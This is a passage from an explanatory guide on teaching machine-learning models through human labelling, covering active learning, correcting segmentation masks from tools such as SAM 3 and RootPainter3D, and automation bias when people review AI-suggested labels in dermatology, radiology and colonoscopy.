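
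In these runs, a program simulated the annotator by revealing existing labels and counting the clicks that the original annotators had recorded. Clicks are also a poor measure of time. In a study of real annotators by Benenson and colleagues, which Sporring summarises, people took about four seconds to judge an outline that needed no clicks. The CEREALS result is a good reason to include labelling effort in the selection rule, but a project should time its own annotators before expecting to halve their hours.

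### Errors that the model never queries

The model's most dangerous mistake in the table is on the melanoma next to a plaster, and both rules rank that photograph last. Because of the plaster shortcut, the model classifies it as benign with 99% confidence. Selection by uncertainty favours images near the model's current boundary between categories, and this one is far from the boundary, on the wrong side.

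BALD helps only if the candidate models disagree. *Bayesian active learning for production, a systematic study and a reusable library* says that measuring disagreement addresses overconfidence in deep networks, and it can when the candidates have learned different rules. But if they all come from one network trained on the dermatologist's 2,000 photographs, they may all rely on the plaster and so agree.

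Random selection may take a while to find such an image. If 20 of a dermatologist's 10,000 unlabelled photographs show a melanoma beside a plaster, a random sample of 200 has only about a one in three chance of including any of them. If she suspects that plasters are a problem, she can do much better by looking through the photographs that contain one. But she may not think of plasters, so she should also look through some of the model's most confident outputs in each category.

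Another option is to compare the model with a different kind of model. In *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning*, Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos studied a tool for text classifiers that could use a simpler model, based on word counts, to find documents the main model had probably got wrong. An image project could do something similar with a second classifier that sees only the cropped lesion. The melanoma would then come up for review because the two models disagree about it, even if the first is confident.

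### How people choose examples

People don't seem to choose the pair of examples that is optimal under teaching dimension. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. The participants arranged photographs of common objects along a ruler by how graspable they were, labelled each one, and then held up as few as they thought necessary, about eight on average.

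None of the 31 participants started near the cut-off. Twenty began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with something else. In interviews, most said they wanted to begin with clear examples. Fourteen alternated between the extremes and worked inwards, fourteen moved along the ruler in one direction, and three showed only graspable objects. Those three were all in the group that could explain their choices to the robot in their own words, so they may have felt that the explanation made counterexamples unnecessary.

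The robot followed people's movements with its gaze but learned nothing, so the experiment shows how people begin a lesson but not how they respond to a learner's mistakes.

Khan and colleagues suggest why it may be sensible to start with clear examples rather than borderline ones. Suppose the learner considers ten features, each running from 0 to 1, of which only one matters. It picks at random among the single-feature cut-offs that fit the examples so far. Two examples from either side of the true cut-off are nearly identical on the relevant feature, so only a very narrow range of cut-offs on that feature fits them. On each irrelevant feature they differ by a third on average, and any cut-off in that gap also fits. The learner therefore almost always picks an irrelevant feature and labels new examples correctly half the time.

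If the true cut-off is 0.5, the positive example sits at a and the negative one at b, and the gaps on the irrelevant features add up to c, the expected error is

[(a − 0.5)² + (0.5 − b)² + c] ÷ [2 × (a − b + c)]

With nine irrelevant features, c averages 3. Two examples at the cut-off give an error of 50%, and the best possible pair, at 0.94 and 0.06, only reduces it to 44%. Further examples help more, because each one makes it less likely that some irrelevant feature still separates the two categories by chance. By the fourth pair, c averages about 0.03, the best positions are closer to the cut-off, at about 0.61 and 0.39, and the error is roughly 11%.

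A deep network combines many features at once, so these percentages don't apply to it. The same order may still be useful, starting with clear cases that differ in everything irrelevant and moving towards borderline cases once the model has roughly learned the concept.

People can also learn to choose better. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014, cited by Sporring) studied both natural teaching and guidance suited to a particular learner. In robot-teaching experiments, people didn't choose the best examples on their own, but they taught much faster when they followed the best strategy, parts of which came more naturally than others. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the learner's software could guide the teacher by analogy. The software doesn't have her cut-off, but it can show her that someone teaching a cut-off of 0.3 would do well to label examples at 0.29 and 0.31.

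Wall and colleagues found less benefit from guidance. They had 24 novices build a text classifier in 45 minutes. Some received notifications suggesting when to change how they picked documents. The guided group's median F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed items and false alarms) was 0.24, against 0.22 for the unguided group, and the difference was not statistically significant. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

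### What novices fail to vary

Image models need varied training images, and novices often vary some properties but not others. In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020) asked 100 crowd workers to train a recogniser for three similar objects in their homes, such as three spice jars. Each person took 30 photographs of each object, tested the recogniser on 15 new photographs, and then trained it again from scratch. The instructions were to build a recogniser that would work "anywhere, anytime, for anyone".

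| Property | People who varied it in training | People who varied it in testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size in the frame | 65 | 57 |
| Viewpoint | 63 | 49 |
| Background | 39 | 21 |
| Lighting | 19 | 6 |

Only 11 people varied all four properties in their first training set, and 23 varied none. Some of those 23 thought a good teacher should keep the pictures the same. Another 47 varied a property for only one or two of the three objects.

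A model can learn to use the background as a shortcut instead of recognizing the object. Suppose someone photographs the curry jar 30 times on a black stove and the cumin jar 30 times on a wooden table. The rule "dark surface means curry" labels all 60 photographs correctly without using the jars. A model that learns this rule will output "curry" when the cumin jar is on the stove. One participant suspected this kind of mix-up between a black stove and the black cap of another jar.

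Photographing only the curry in several places solves only part of the problem. If 15 of its photographs show the stove and 15 the table, while every cumin photograph shows the table, the stove still predicts "curry" every time. Each jar has to appear in each place about equally often. If every photograph of every jar shows the same table, the background can't predict the label, but the model hasn't been trained on other backgrounds and may fail elsewhere.

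The participants' own tests rarely exposed such problems. Thirty people didn't vary their test photographs at all. The 22 who said they would change nothing had an average F1 score of 0.98 on their own tests, but that may largely be because they tested in the same conditions as they trained. On the second attempt, the only significant change in the photographs was that fewer people varied the background. The average score stayed at 0.75.

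Hong and colleagues also found that people who took more training photographs against plain backgrounds tended to get lower scores. This is weak evidence that plain backgrounds lower scores, because everyone had different objects and a different test, and all the measured habits together explained only 28% of the variation. A common set of test photographs would have given stronger evidence, but it wasn't possible because each person chose their own objects.

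A teacher who works from an existing collection may have no chance to add variety. Yang, Suh and colleagues interviewed 14 people without formal training in machine learning and surveyed another 98 for *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models*. Most had started because they already had a dataset. If the data were insufficient for their problem, they tended to change the problem instead of collecting more. For the dermatologist, that would mean accepting whatever plasters and lighting appear in the clinics' images.

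### Combining the methods

Experienced teachers switch between ways of choosing what to label. Wall and colleagues watched six experts build text classifiers. The experts typically searched for clear positive examples by keyword, then took random documents to find varied negative ones. Once they had a rough model, they labelled documents it classified with low confidence. When the categories were well separated, they looked for documents it was likely to have got wrong. This sequence starts with clear cases, as Khan and colleagues recommend, and doesn't rely on the model's uncertainty to find errors it makes with high confidence.

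*VILOD* (Holm, 2025) tries a similar mixture for object detection. This labelling tool displays the image collection as a map, with similar images close together, and shows where the model is uncertain and which images an active-learning rule suggests. The user decides which ones to label. Starting from a pretrained detector, Holm compared automatic selection by uncertainty with three strategies for using the tool: focusing on the structure of the collection, focusing on uncertainty, and combining all the available information. All three were competitive with automatic selection, and the combined strategy produced the best final detector. The comparison rests on three worked use cases, so a small lead could come from the particular images chosen or the user's skill.

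Automatic selection doesn't reliably beat random selection either. Sporring describes two segmentation studies from 2026 with mixed results. In XpertLoop, which retrains a model on scans that experts have corrected, selection by entropy alone sometimes did worse than random selection. A rule that combined entropy with size needed fewer rounds than random selection to perform well, but the best rule varied by dataset. The project also used test-set performance to decide when to stop, so the test set was no longer an independent check.

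Torpey and colleagues studied a system that uses completed images as context for later ones. The order of the images affected both the quality of the outlines and the number of simulated corrections, but putting uncertain images first beat a random order only with the best starting image. Torpey and colleagues identified that image after seeing the results, which a person starting a new project can't do.

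Given these results, a project should compare active learning with random selection on its own images before relying on it. The dermatologist could label 200 photographs chosen at random and 200 chosen by the model, train one model on each set, and test both on the same random sample of held-out images. Test images picked for their difficulty would distort the score. The sample also needs enough rare cases, such as melanomas beside plasters, or the comparison will miss the errors that matter most to her patients.

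## Correcting outlines and boxes that the model has drawn

The dermatologist now wants to measure how irregular each mole's border is, so she needs an outline of every mole. She has a segmentation model draw each outline and then corrects it, instead of tracing them all by hand. If the tool only revises the current outline, a careless stroke spoils the outline in one photograph, but if the tool retrains the model on her corrections, that stroke can make the model's outlines worse in many others.

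### How a mark becomes input

| What the teacher does | What the software stores | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks once | One position, labelled "object" or "not object" | Where the edge runs |
| Paints a scribble | A set of pixels with the same label | Every unpainted pixel |
| Draws a box | The positions of its corners | Which pixels inside the box belong to the object |
| Redraws the edge | A label for every pixel, inside or outside | Nothing, if the edge is right |

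A neural network computes only with numbers, so the software has to translate these marks. The best-known models that accept them are the Segment Anything family from Meta. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe the third version, which revises an outline like this:

1. An image encoder computes features for each place in the photograph, in the form of lists of numbers. It does this once and keeps the result for the whole interaction.
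2. The teacher clicks on the mole. A prompt encoder converts the click into another list of numbers, which represents its position and whether it means "object" or "not object".
3. A mask decoder combines the encoded click with the image features and computes a mask. One click can be ambiguous, since a click on a bicycle's tyre could mean the tyre or the whole bicycle. The decoder therefore computes three masks with confidence scores, and the software shows the one with the highest score.
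4. The teacher clicks "not object" where the mask spills onto healthy skin, or "object" where it stops short. The decoder then computes a new mask from the clicks and the stored features.

Only the clicks change from one mask to the next, not the weights.

The first step can be slow, but later clicks need only the decoder. *SAMJ* (2025), which presents an annotation tool for biologists, describes the initial delay as a particular limitation with large microscopy images.

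The first few clicks improve the outline most. Across 37 datasets, SAM 3 reached an average IoU of 0.66 after one click, 0.81 after three and 0.85 after five. A teacher who needs a very precise edge may do better to redraw the part that is still wrong than to keep clicking.

SAM 3 can also look for every object that matches a short phrase, such as "striped cat". If it misses one, the teacher draws a positive box around it, and the model searches for similar objects elsewhere in the image. A negative box around a false detection can suppress similar ones. The boxes have to agree with the phrase, so a box around a tail won't change the meaning of "fish" to "fish tail".

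Carion and colleagues tested this with a simulated user and a score from 0 to 100 that combines finding the right objects with outlining them well. After three example boxes, the score was 21.6 points higher than with the phrase alone, but only 2.0 points higher than when the simulated user fixed objects one at a time with ideal corrections. The gains levelled off after four boxes, because another example can't repair a badly drawn mask. Correcting individual masks at that point raised the score again. It therefore makes sense to identify the right objects before fixing their outlines.

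### Retraining on the corrections

If the model cuts off the edge of every mole that has hair across it, a teacher using prompts has to fix the same error in every such photograph. Retraining can stop the model from making the error.

In *RootPainter3D* (Smith, Petersen and colleagues, 2021), a physician outlined hearts in CT scans of radiotherapy patients. Doctors need these outlines to limit the radiation dose to the heart. The physician first drew a box around the region, and the model marked the heart in blue. She painted missed parts of the heart red and wrongly included tissue green, then saved the scan and opened the next.

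Meanwhile, a program on a server keeps training the model on batches of four annotated scans. It compares the model's output with her labels only at the voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels) she painted, then adjusts the weights. It sets aside about one scan in six for checking. A newly trained version replaces the one in use only if it has a higher Dice score on the marks in those scans.

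Cellpose 2.0 requires more work on each image than RootPainter3D. The person corrects and completes all the masks, and the model then retrains on the whole image. Cellpose 2.0 treats any pixel outside the masks as background, whereas RootPainter3D leaves unpainted voxels unlabeled.

It isn't clear that marking only the errors produces a better model than labelling whole images in the same time. The original two-dimensional RootPainter study compared the two methods on three sets of plant images. Sporring reports that, on held-out images, measurements from the models trained on corrections had an average R² of 0.80 (standard error 0.04) with the reference measurements, against 0.75 (standard error 0.07) for the models trained on full labels. (R² is 1 when one set of measurements predicts the other perfectly.) The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

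Two of the study's authors did all the annotation, which gave six pairs of results. They always made corrections first and full labels second, so practice may have helped full labelling or tiredness may have harmed it. One of them got a better model for root nodules from full labels than from corrections. The results don't rule out a useful advantage for either method.

### How much time it saves

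The heart study recorded in detail how time per image fell as one physician outlined 933 hearts in RootPainter3D. She also outlined the first ten and the last ten in Eclipse, a standard clinical program, drawing every third slice and letting the software fill in the rest. The last ten hearts took 2 minutes 2 seconds each in RootPainter3D and 7 minutes 1 second in Eclipse.

RootPainter3D was slower at first because its model started from random weights and she corrected every slice. Its time per heart fell below the Eclipse average only after about 110 hearts, so a clinic with 100 scans would lose time by using it. Even after that point, she still had to make up the time already lost. As a hypothetical example, if the first 110 hearts each took three minutes longer than manual outlining and each later heart saved four minutes, it would take another 83 hearts to recover the extra 330 minutes.

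The quality of the outlines is harder to judge. Smith and colleagues compared three versions of the same hearts:

| Outlines compared | Mean Dice |
| --- | --- |
| Model's prediction and Eclipse | 0.945 |
| Corrected prediction and Eclipse | 0.952 |
| Model's prediction and corrected prediction | 0.991 |

These averages must come from late in the project, because the model's first prediction had a Dice of only 0.2. The corrected outlines are much closer to the model's than to those the physician drew by hand. She may have accepted edges that she would have drawn elsewhere. Smith and colleagues suggest, more favourably, that much of the heart's border is ambiguous in a CT scan and that someone correcting an outline attends to the clear errors. Having her correct some outlines from a different model would help separate the two explanations, because if she trusted the models too much, her corrections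 would stay close to whichever outline she started with.

Much of the correction time went on small changes to the border that probably had little effect on the radiation dose. In the last 300 hearts, only four predictions changed the calculated mean dose by more than 1 gray. Among the last 600 hearts, two predictions had far more serious errors, with a Dice below 0.9. Both were in patients with a large tumour beside the heart, who are also likely to receive a high dose there. A teacher with limited time would do better to check scans with unusual anatomy closely and leave tiny border differences alone.

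The study XpertLoop (Sporring, 2026) found that correcting the output of fully trained models saved up to 90.3% of the time needed to outline kidneys by hand, but at most 48.2% for tumours. One radiologist did each timed task, and the two methods were timed on different scans, so the percentages could vary a good deal with another radiologist or other scans. They also exclude the time spent training the models. For tumours, the estimated saving was $5.63 per examination, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of $7.26 to a gain of $26.09. That estimate excludes the cost of the computers and of developing the system.

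Cellpose 2.0 measured effort by the number of objects that a person had to draw. One annotator worked on five training images in each of two categories:

| Procedure | Objects drawn, first category | Objects drawn, second category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotation without a model in the loop | 663 | 897 |
| Retraining after each image, from scratch | 370 | 528 |
| Retraining after each image, from a pretrained model | 167 | 158 |

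Repeated retraining saved the annotator from drawing 293 objects in the first category and 369 in the second. Starting from a pretrained model saved another 203 and 370, so the benefit would probably be much smaller without a suitable pretrained model. With 100 to 200 drawn objects, the model's score on test images came close to the annotator's agreement with their own repeated outlines. These counts don't include the time spent checking masks that the model drew correctly, so drawing a quarter as many objects doesn't cut the session to a quarter of its length.

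### Choosing between prompts and retraining

Prompts suit projects that have few images or cover many kinds of object. They also suit projects whose final product is the outlines, if a person will check each one anyway. Retraining suits long runs of similar images in which the same error keeps coming back. It also makes sense when the model will later have to work without a person to supply clicks.

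Retraining a model on an annotator's corrections is not always faster than using an existing model without retraining, even over a series of images. Sporring describes a preprint by Dendukuri and colleagues in which two trained annotators worked on surgical videos. Annotating a video took 6.34 minutes by hand, 3.56 minutes with a model that learned from their corrections, and 1.60 minutes with SAM 2, which carries a mask from one frame to the next. The two models also differed in other ways, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of retraining. Still, the result suggests trying an existing promptable model before setting up a training server.

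Retraining the network on a single scan, as BIFSeg does, can also improve the outline enough to be worthwhile for a difficult scan. When two clinical users tested it on brain tumours, BIFSeg reached a Dice score of 0.881 for the whole tumour, against 0.852 for an older method that refines the outline without retraining the network. Both methods started from the same outlines and received the same scribbles, so the gain must come from how BIFSeg used the scribbles.

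The methods also work well together. The dermatologist can fix each mole's outline with a few clicks, save the finished masks, and later use them to fine-tune the model, or continue its training, on her own images. She will probably need to fine-tune it if she wants it to find things by name, since Carion and colleagues acknowledge that SAM 3 struggles with specialised concepts it wasn't trained on, such as medical terms. The ability to outline whatever a person clicks on carries over more easily to new kinds of image.

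Anyone comparing tools for correcting outlines should test the resulting model as well as the outlines. In the organoid test in Segment Anything for Microscopy (2025), CellPose did better on the outlines, but the Segment Anything version did better on the test images. Its lead there was 0.09, which was fairly large compared with the variation between annotators (a standard deviation of 0.02 for the Segment Anything version and 0.05 for CellPose). Both tools were about ten times as fast as manual outlining, which took 6.7 seconds per object.

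The test doesn't show why the order reversed, because the two tools started from different pretrained models. CellPose's lower test score may come from its network rather than from the labels people made with it. Training the same network on both sets of labels would show which is the cause. But someone who has to buy or install a complete tool can still use the comparison, because the tool includes both interface and network.

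### Simulated clicks and real ones

Testing every new model with hundreds of people would be expensive, so researchers usually have a program do the clicking. The program compares the model's mask with the reference mask, clicks inside the largest wrong region, and repeats until the mask is good enough. Meta also trained SAM 3 on simulated corrections. For up to five rounds, a program drew a positive box around a missed object or a negative box around a confident false detection.

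A real annotator has no reference mask, so she has to notice errors herself. She may click near an error's edge or choose a smaller error that catches her eye. RClicks, a project by Antonov and colleagues, collected 475,544 real clicks and used them to train a model of where people click. Sporring reports that segmentation models needed about 5 to 29% more of these realistic clicks than conventional simulated ones to reach an IoU of 0.90. If a published test gives an average of 10 clicks, a buyer should plan for about 10.5 to 13.

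Even that may be optimistic for difficult images. The test stopped at 20 clicks, so an image that reached the limit with both kinds of clicking added nothing to the measured difference, even if it would be much harder for a person. For the later clicks, the researchers also picked out errors for people to correct, which is easier than having to search the whole image.

Benenson and colleagues (2019) had 100 full-time annotators correct masks in three rounds, days apart, with up to four clicks per mask in each round. The annotators spent an average of 10.8, 11.7 and 11.9 seconds per mask in the three rounds. When they made no clicks, they took about four seconds to inspect a mask. If inspection took as long in these rounds, it accounted for about a third of the time.

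The later rounds were probably slower because the remaining errors were smaller and harder to find. Rounds with four clicks were faster than rounds with three, possibly because people can stop once they have used all four clicks, while those who stop at three have first searched for another error. An estimate that assumes a fixed time per click would wrongly show four-click rounds as slower.

The study's headline comparison, about 34 seconds per mask against 108 for a hand-drawn polygon, deserves some caution too. Benenson and colleagues estimated the 108 seconds from the speed recorded for an older dataset, adjusted for the number of corners, and did not time the same people on both tasks. Their records of the corrections were also useful for predicting the quality of a finished mask. A program could do this from details such as the number of clicks, the distance from each click to the mask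 and how much the mask changed. A project could use these predictions to decide which masks to check again.

### What an untouched region means

Suppose the dermatologist corrects the left edge of the outline around a mole and saves the photograph. The log of her corrections doesn't show whether she approved the right edge, never looked at it, missed a mistake there, or saw a small mistake and decided it wasn't worth fixing.

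In an invented example, a model outlines 1,000 stretches of border and gets 100 of them wrong. The dermatologist looks at 80% of the stretches, recognises 75% of the errors she looks at, and fixes 70% of those she recognises. She therefore corrects 100 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70 = 42 errors and leaves 58. If the training program treats the 958 untouched stretches as confirmed, it receives 42 corrections and 58 wrong labels.

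The wrong labels are particularly harmful because they agree with the model. For each pixel, a common measure of error is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the pixel's label. Take a pixel of healthy skin to which the model gives a 70% chance of being mole:

| How the program treats the pixel | Error | Effect of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The teacher painted it "skin" | −ln 0.3 = 1.20 | Lowers the probability of "mole" |
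| Untouched, and left out | 0 | No direct effect |
| Untouched, and treated as confirmed "mole" | −ln 0.7 = 0.36 | Raises the probability of "mole" |

In the last case, training makes the model confident in a mistake it was previously unsure about. Active learning that selects examples by uncertainty will then skip the mistake, and the teacher may find it harder to question a mask with a high score.

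RootPainter3D avoids this by leaving unpainted voxels out of the calculation. But its labels come mostly from places where an earlier version of the model went wrong, so a model can improve there and get worse elsewhere. The check on set-aside scans may miss this because it also uses only the painted voxels. The teacher can reduce this risk by also painting some areas that the model has got right. Annotators in the original RootPainter study marked clear examples first and made corrections afterwards.

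Regions the physician left untouched also affect reported accuracy. The Dice of 0.991 between predicted and corrected hearts counts every untouched voxel as correct. It is a fair measure of how much she changed, but it overstates the model's accuracy if she missed any errors.

Better records can resolve part of the ambiguity. The software can store which part of the image was on screen and which version of the model drew the mask. It can also offer separate buttons for "checked, nothing to change" and "skip". Sporring recommends recording a response even when it contains no marks. A person who presses "checked" may still have overlooked an error, so someone should also outline a random sample of the untouched regions without seeing the model's outlines.

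### Annotation for Segment Anything 3

Meta made checking for missed objects a separate task when it built the training data for SAM 3, a collection that includes 5.2 million images with 52 million masks of high quality. Each image went through the following steps:

1. One AI model proposes short phrases for objects in the image, and a segmentation model draws a mask around everything that seems to match a phrase.
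2. A verifier accepts or rejects each mask, depending on whether it fits the phrase and has a good outline.
3. A verifier decides whether the accepted masks cover every object that matches the phrase.
4. If they don't, a person adds, removes or edits masks, using clicks and the first version of Segment Anything. The person can cover a crowd of inseparable objects with one group mask, or reject a phrase that is too vague.

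By the end of the third step, a person or a program has judged that the untouched part of the image contains no more matching objects.

People did all the verification at first. Meta then fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a model that processes both text and images, on their decisions so it could take over the second and third steps. These AI verifiers agreed with the reference decision on 77.7% of individual masks, compared with 75.0% for a human verifier. When checking whether any objects were missing, they scored 81.1%, compared with 81.8% for humans.

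Those references were majority votes among other annotators. An AI verifier trained on many people's decisions may predict the majority vote well, even where the majority is wrong. The percentages therefore support using the verifier in place of one more annotator of the same kind. They don't establish that 77.7% of its decisions are correct, and they don't show how it compares with specialists such as radiologists.

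Carion and colleagues timed four procedures on detailed food and drink categories, which neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers had trained on for this test. The times are seconds per pair of image and phrase:

| Procedure | Object present | Object absent | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person starts from the phrase alone | 236 | 71 | 90 |
| Person starts from the model's masks | 205 | 70 | 86 |
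| People verify, then correct | 207 | 30 | 50 |
| AI verifies, people correct | 152 | 6 | 23 |

The model's masks alone saved almost no time on average. Splitting the work into separate decisions brought the average down to 50 seconds, and AI verification more than halved that. But phrases for objects that are not in the image, such as "tabby cat" for a picture of a Siamese cat, have a weight of 88.5% in the average. Meta includes many of these phrases to teach the model what not to mark. They account for about 58 of the 67 seconds saved between the first procedure and the last. When the object was present and someone had to get its outline right, the time fell by 36%.

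A hospital that outlines a tumour in every scan should therefore expect a figure closer to the 36%, if its scans and experts are at all similar. Carion and colleagues also infer from the verifiers' accuracy that the four procedures gave similar quality, and don't report a direct comparison of the finished masks.

For video, starting from the model's proposals was slower. When people did all the checking, each pair of video and phrase took 3,221 seconds with the proposals and 2,307 seconds with the phrase alone. But people found 9% more objects with the proposals, probably because the proposals drew attention to places they would have missed. People verified all the video data. Meta's *SAM 3.1* model card describes a successor that adds a shared memory for processing several objects together, which doesn't change how people correct its masks.

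Meta also tested annotation without people in a new subject area, food and drink. It trained one model on images that only AI had verified, and another on images that people had verified and corrected. With enough images, the first model caught up with the second, as long as training also included high-quality general images. Without those, the gap was wider, and Carion and colleagues attribute it mainly to objects that the AI-only process had left without a mask. Finding missing objects is therefore still a good use of an annotator's time, even when the existing masks look right.

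## Reviewing labels that the model has suggested

Once the dermatologist's model has learned something about mole borders, it can fill in "regular" or "irregular" for each new photograph. Practitioners call this suggested label a pre-annotation. The dermatologist still judges whether the border is regular, but she only has to accept or change the model's label instead of entering one herself.

The reviewer now sees the model's label before she has formed her own opinion. People who start from a given answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. If she could have called a slightly notched border either way, she may call it "irregular" because that word is already on the screen. Agreeing also takes less effort, since she can accept a label with one key press, while changing it takes a second look and, for an outline, some redrawing.

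In detection and segmentation, the model can also miss objects. Suppose a photograph of a patient's back shows 20 moles and the model has drawn boxes around 17. The dermatologist can check those boxes one by one, but nothing on the screen marks the other three. To find them, she has to search the whole photograph, as she would without the model.

### Counting a reviewer's errors

Undercorrection means leaving a wrong suggestion in place, and overcorrection means changing a right one. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measure undercorrection as a share of the wrong suggestions and overcorrection as a share of the right ones. If e is the share of suggestions that are wrong, u the undercorrection rate and o the overcorrection rate, then

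final error = e × u + (1 − e) × o

In an invented example, a model labels 1,000 photographs and gets 100 wrong. The reviewer corrects 60 of the 100 wrong labels but changes 9 of the 900 correct labels to wrong ones. That leaves 40 + 9 = 49 wrong labels, or 4.9%. If she mislabels 6% of photographs when she works without suggestions, reviewing the model's labels is more accurate and probably faster.

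A second reviewer also spoils 9 correct labels but fixes only 40 of the model's 100 errors. She leaves 60 + 9 = 69 wrong labels, or 6.9%, which is worse than unaided labelling at 6%. She may not notice, because her labels are still better than the model's. A reviewer who spoils 9 labels has to fix at least 49 errors to match unaided work.

Both reviewers over-trust the model. Only 900 suggestions are right, but the first reviewer accepts 931 of them and the second accepts 951.

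Even the first reviewer's 4.9% may be a smaller gain over 6% than it looks. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research on text which found that errors are more systematic after pre-annotation and more random when people label without suggestions. A model trained on the labels can partly average out random errors, but it learns errors that recur on the same kind of image.

### An experiment with 2,784 reviewers

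Beck and colleagues tested what leads people to accept wrong suggestions. Crowd workers in the United States looked at tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. On each screen, they saw a figure for one year and one type of emission, were told it came from an AI, and had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions by hand so they could control which ones were wrong.

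Each person reviewed ten tables. The researchers varied three things at random, which gave 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions:

- People who marked a figure as wrong either had to enter the correct one or didn't.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- The most accurate 10% of reviewers either could earn a bonus of £0.75 or couldn't.

The researchers scored only the last seven tables, in which four suggestions were wrong and three were right for everyone.

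The extra work of entering the correct figure made people object to fewer suggestions. They left more errors in place, as one would expect if they were saving effort, but they also wrongly changed fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68%, compared with 66% for the others), but the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for reviewers' characteristics.

The quality of the first three suggestions had no lasting effect on how people treated the other seven. Three may be too few to build or destroy trust, and a session of ten tables can't show what happens after several hundred. The bonus made no consistent difference either. It was small and went to few people, and many errors may have been too hard to spot whatever the reward.

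The best predictor of performance was the reviewer's attitude to AI. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six survey questions about AI and automation. Those with a favourable view missed more errors. The sceptics changed more correct figures, but they caught enough wrong ones to be more accurate overall. Nobody can assign attitudes at random, so something else that sceptics have in common could explain part of the difference.

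It would be a mistake to conclude that sceptics always make better reviewers. Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, which rewards anyone who objects often. Suppose a sceptical reviewer fixes 80% of wrong suggestions and spoils 10% of right ones, while a trusting reviewer fixes 60% and spoils 3%. Their final error depends on how good the model is:

| Reviewer | Four in seven suggestions wrong | One in ten suggestions wrong |
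| --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptical | 15.7% | 11.0% |
| Trusting | 24.1% | 6.7% |

With the better model, the sceptic does more harm than good, since accepting everything would leave only 10% wrong.

Reviewers caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or emission type, but only 31% of those that broke one of the rules for what counts. They spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones, so review times wouldn't have shown which errors they missed.

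The results from these tables apply only partly to photographs. A reviewer can settle a question by looking up a figure in a table, whereas the dermatologist has to judge a notched border. Reviewers did worst on the errors that broke a rule, and those are the closest to her task because she also has to apply a definition. The effect of effort seems likely to apply too, since redrawing an outline takes longer than typing a number. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so we can't tell from it whether the suggestions helped overall.

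### Wrong suggestions in medical images

Studies of radiologists come closer to the dermatologist's situation. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale used to classify mammogram findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

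| Radiologist's experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly after a wrong suggestion.

These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the help from right ones. The study didn't compare the radiologists with their own unaided readings, as Diagnostic Imaging points out. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% correctly on their own, for example, right suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones took away about 40.

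Overall accuracy also depends on the share of suggestions that are wrong. With 30% wrong, the inexperienced radiologists' overall accuracy is 0.70 × 79.7 + 0.30 × 19.8 = 61.7%. If only 5% were wrong and the radiologists reacted in the same way, it would be 76.7%. But they might react differently, because people may check less carefully when errors are rare.

Omissions by the model have a similar effect. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to mark the cancer. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked less at the unmarked cancers, so they probably missed many of them by not searching rather than by misjudging what they saw.

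False alarms can also mislead people, at least inexperienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at scans of blood vessels in the brain. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. The very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. With only nine readers, one or two could account for much of the difference between the groups.

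Telling people that a system makes mistakes doesn't seem to be enough to stop them from following its wrong suggestions. According to the review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable, and experts did so too.

### Where suggestions help

The same review describes a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but also led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2023) cites a labelling study with 54 participants in which suggestions increased both speed and accuracy. In the SAM 3 video work, the model's proposals also helped people find more objects.

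Some of the best evidence of a benefit comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the live video while the doctor examines the bowel. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* concludes that randomised trials consistently show higher detection rates with AI.

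Individual trials vary more than that suggests. *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, a randomised trial, found no significant improvement in adenoma detection, but it cites an Italian trial in which the detection rate rose from 40% to 54%. The review mentions a drawback of the extra detections, a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which may mean unnecessary procedures that don't prevent any cancer.

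The polyp software marks possible polyps while the doctor is already searching for them, which may be why it helps. The dermatologist would get a similar benefit if she looked over the patient's whole back and used the boxes to catch moles she had missed, but not if she looked only inside the boxes.

People who work with suggestions for a long time may also become worse at working without them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI for other examinations. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes between the two periods could explain part of the fall.

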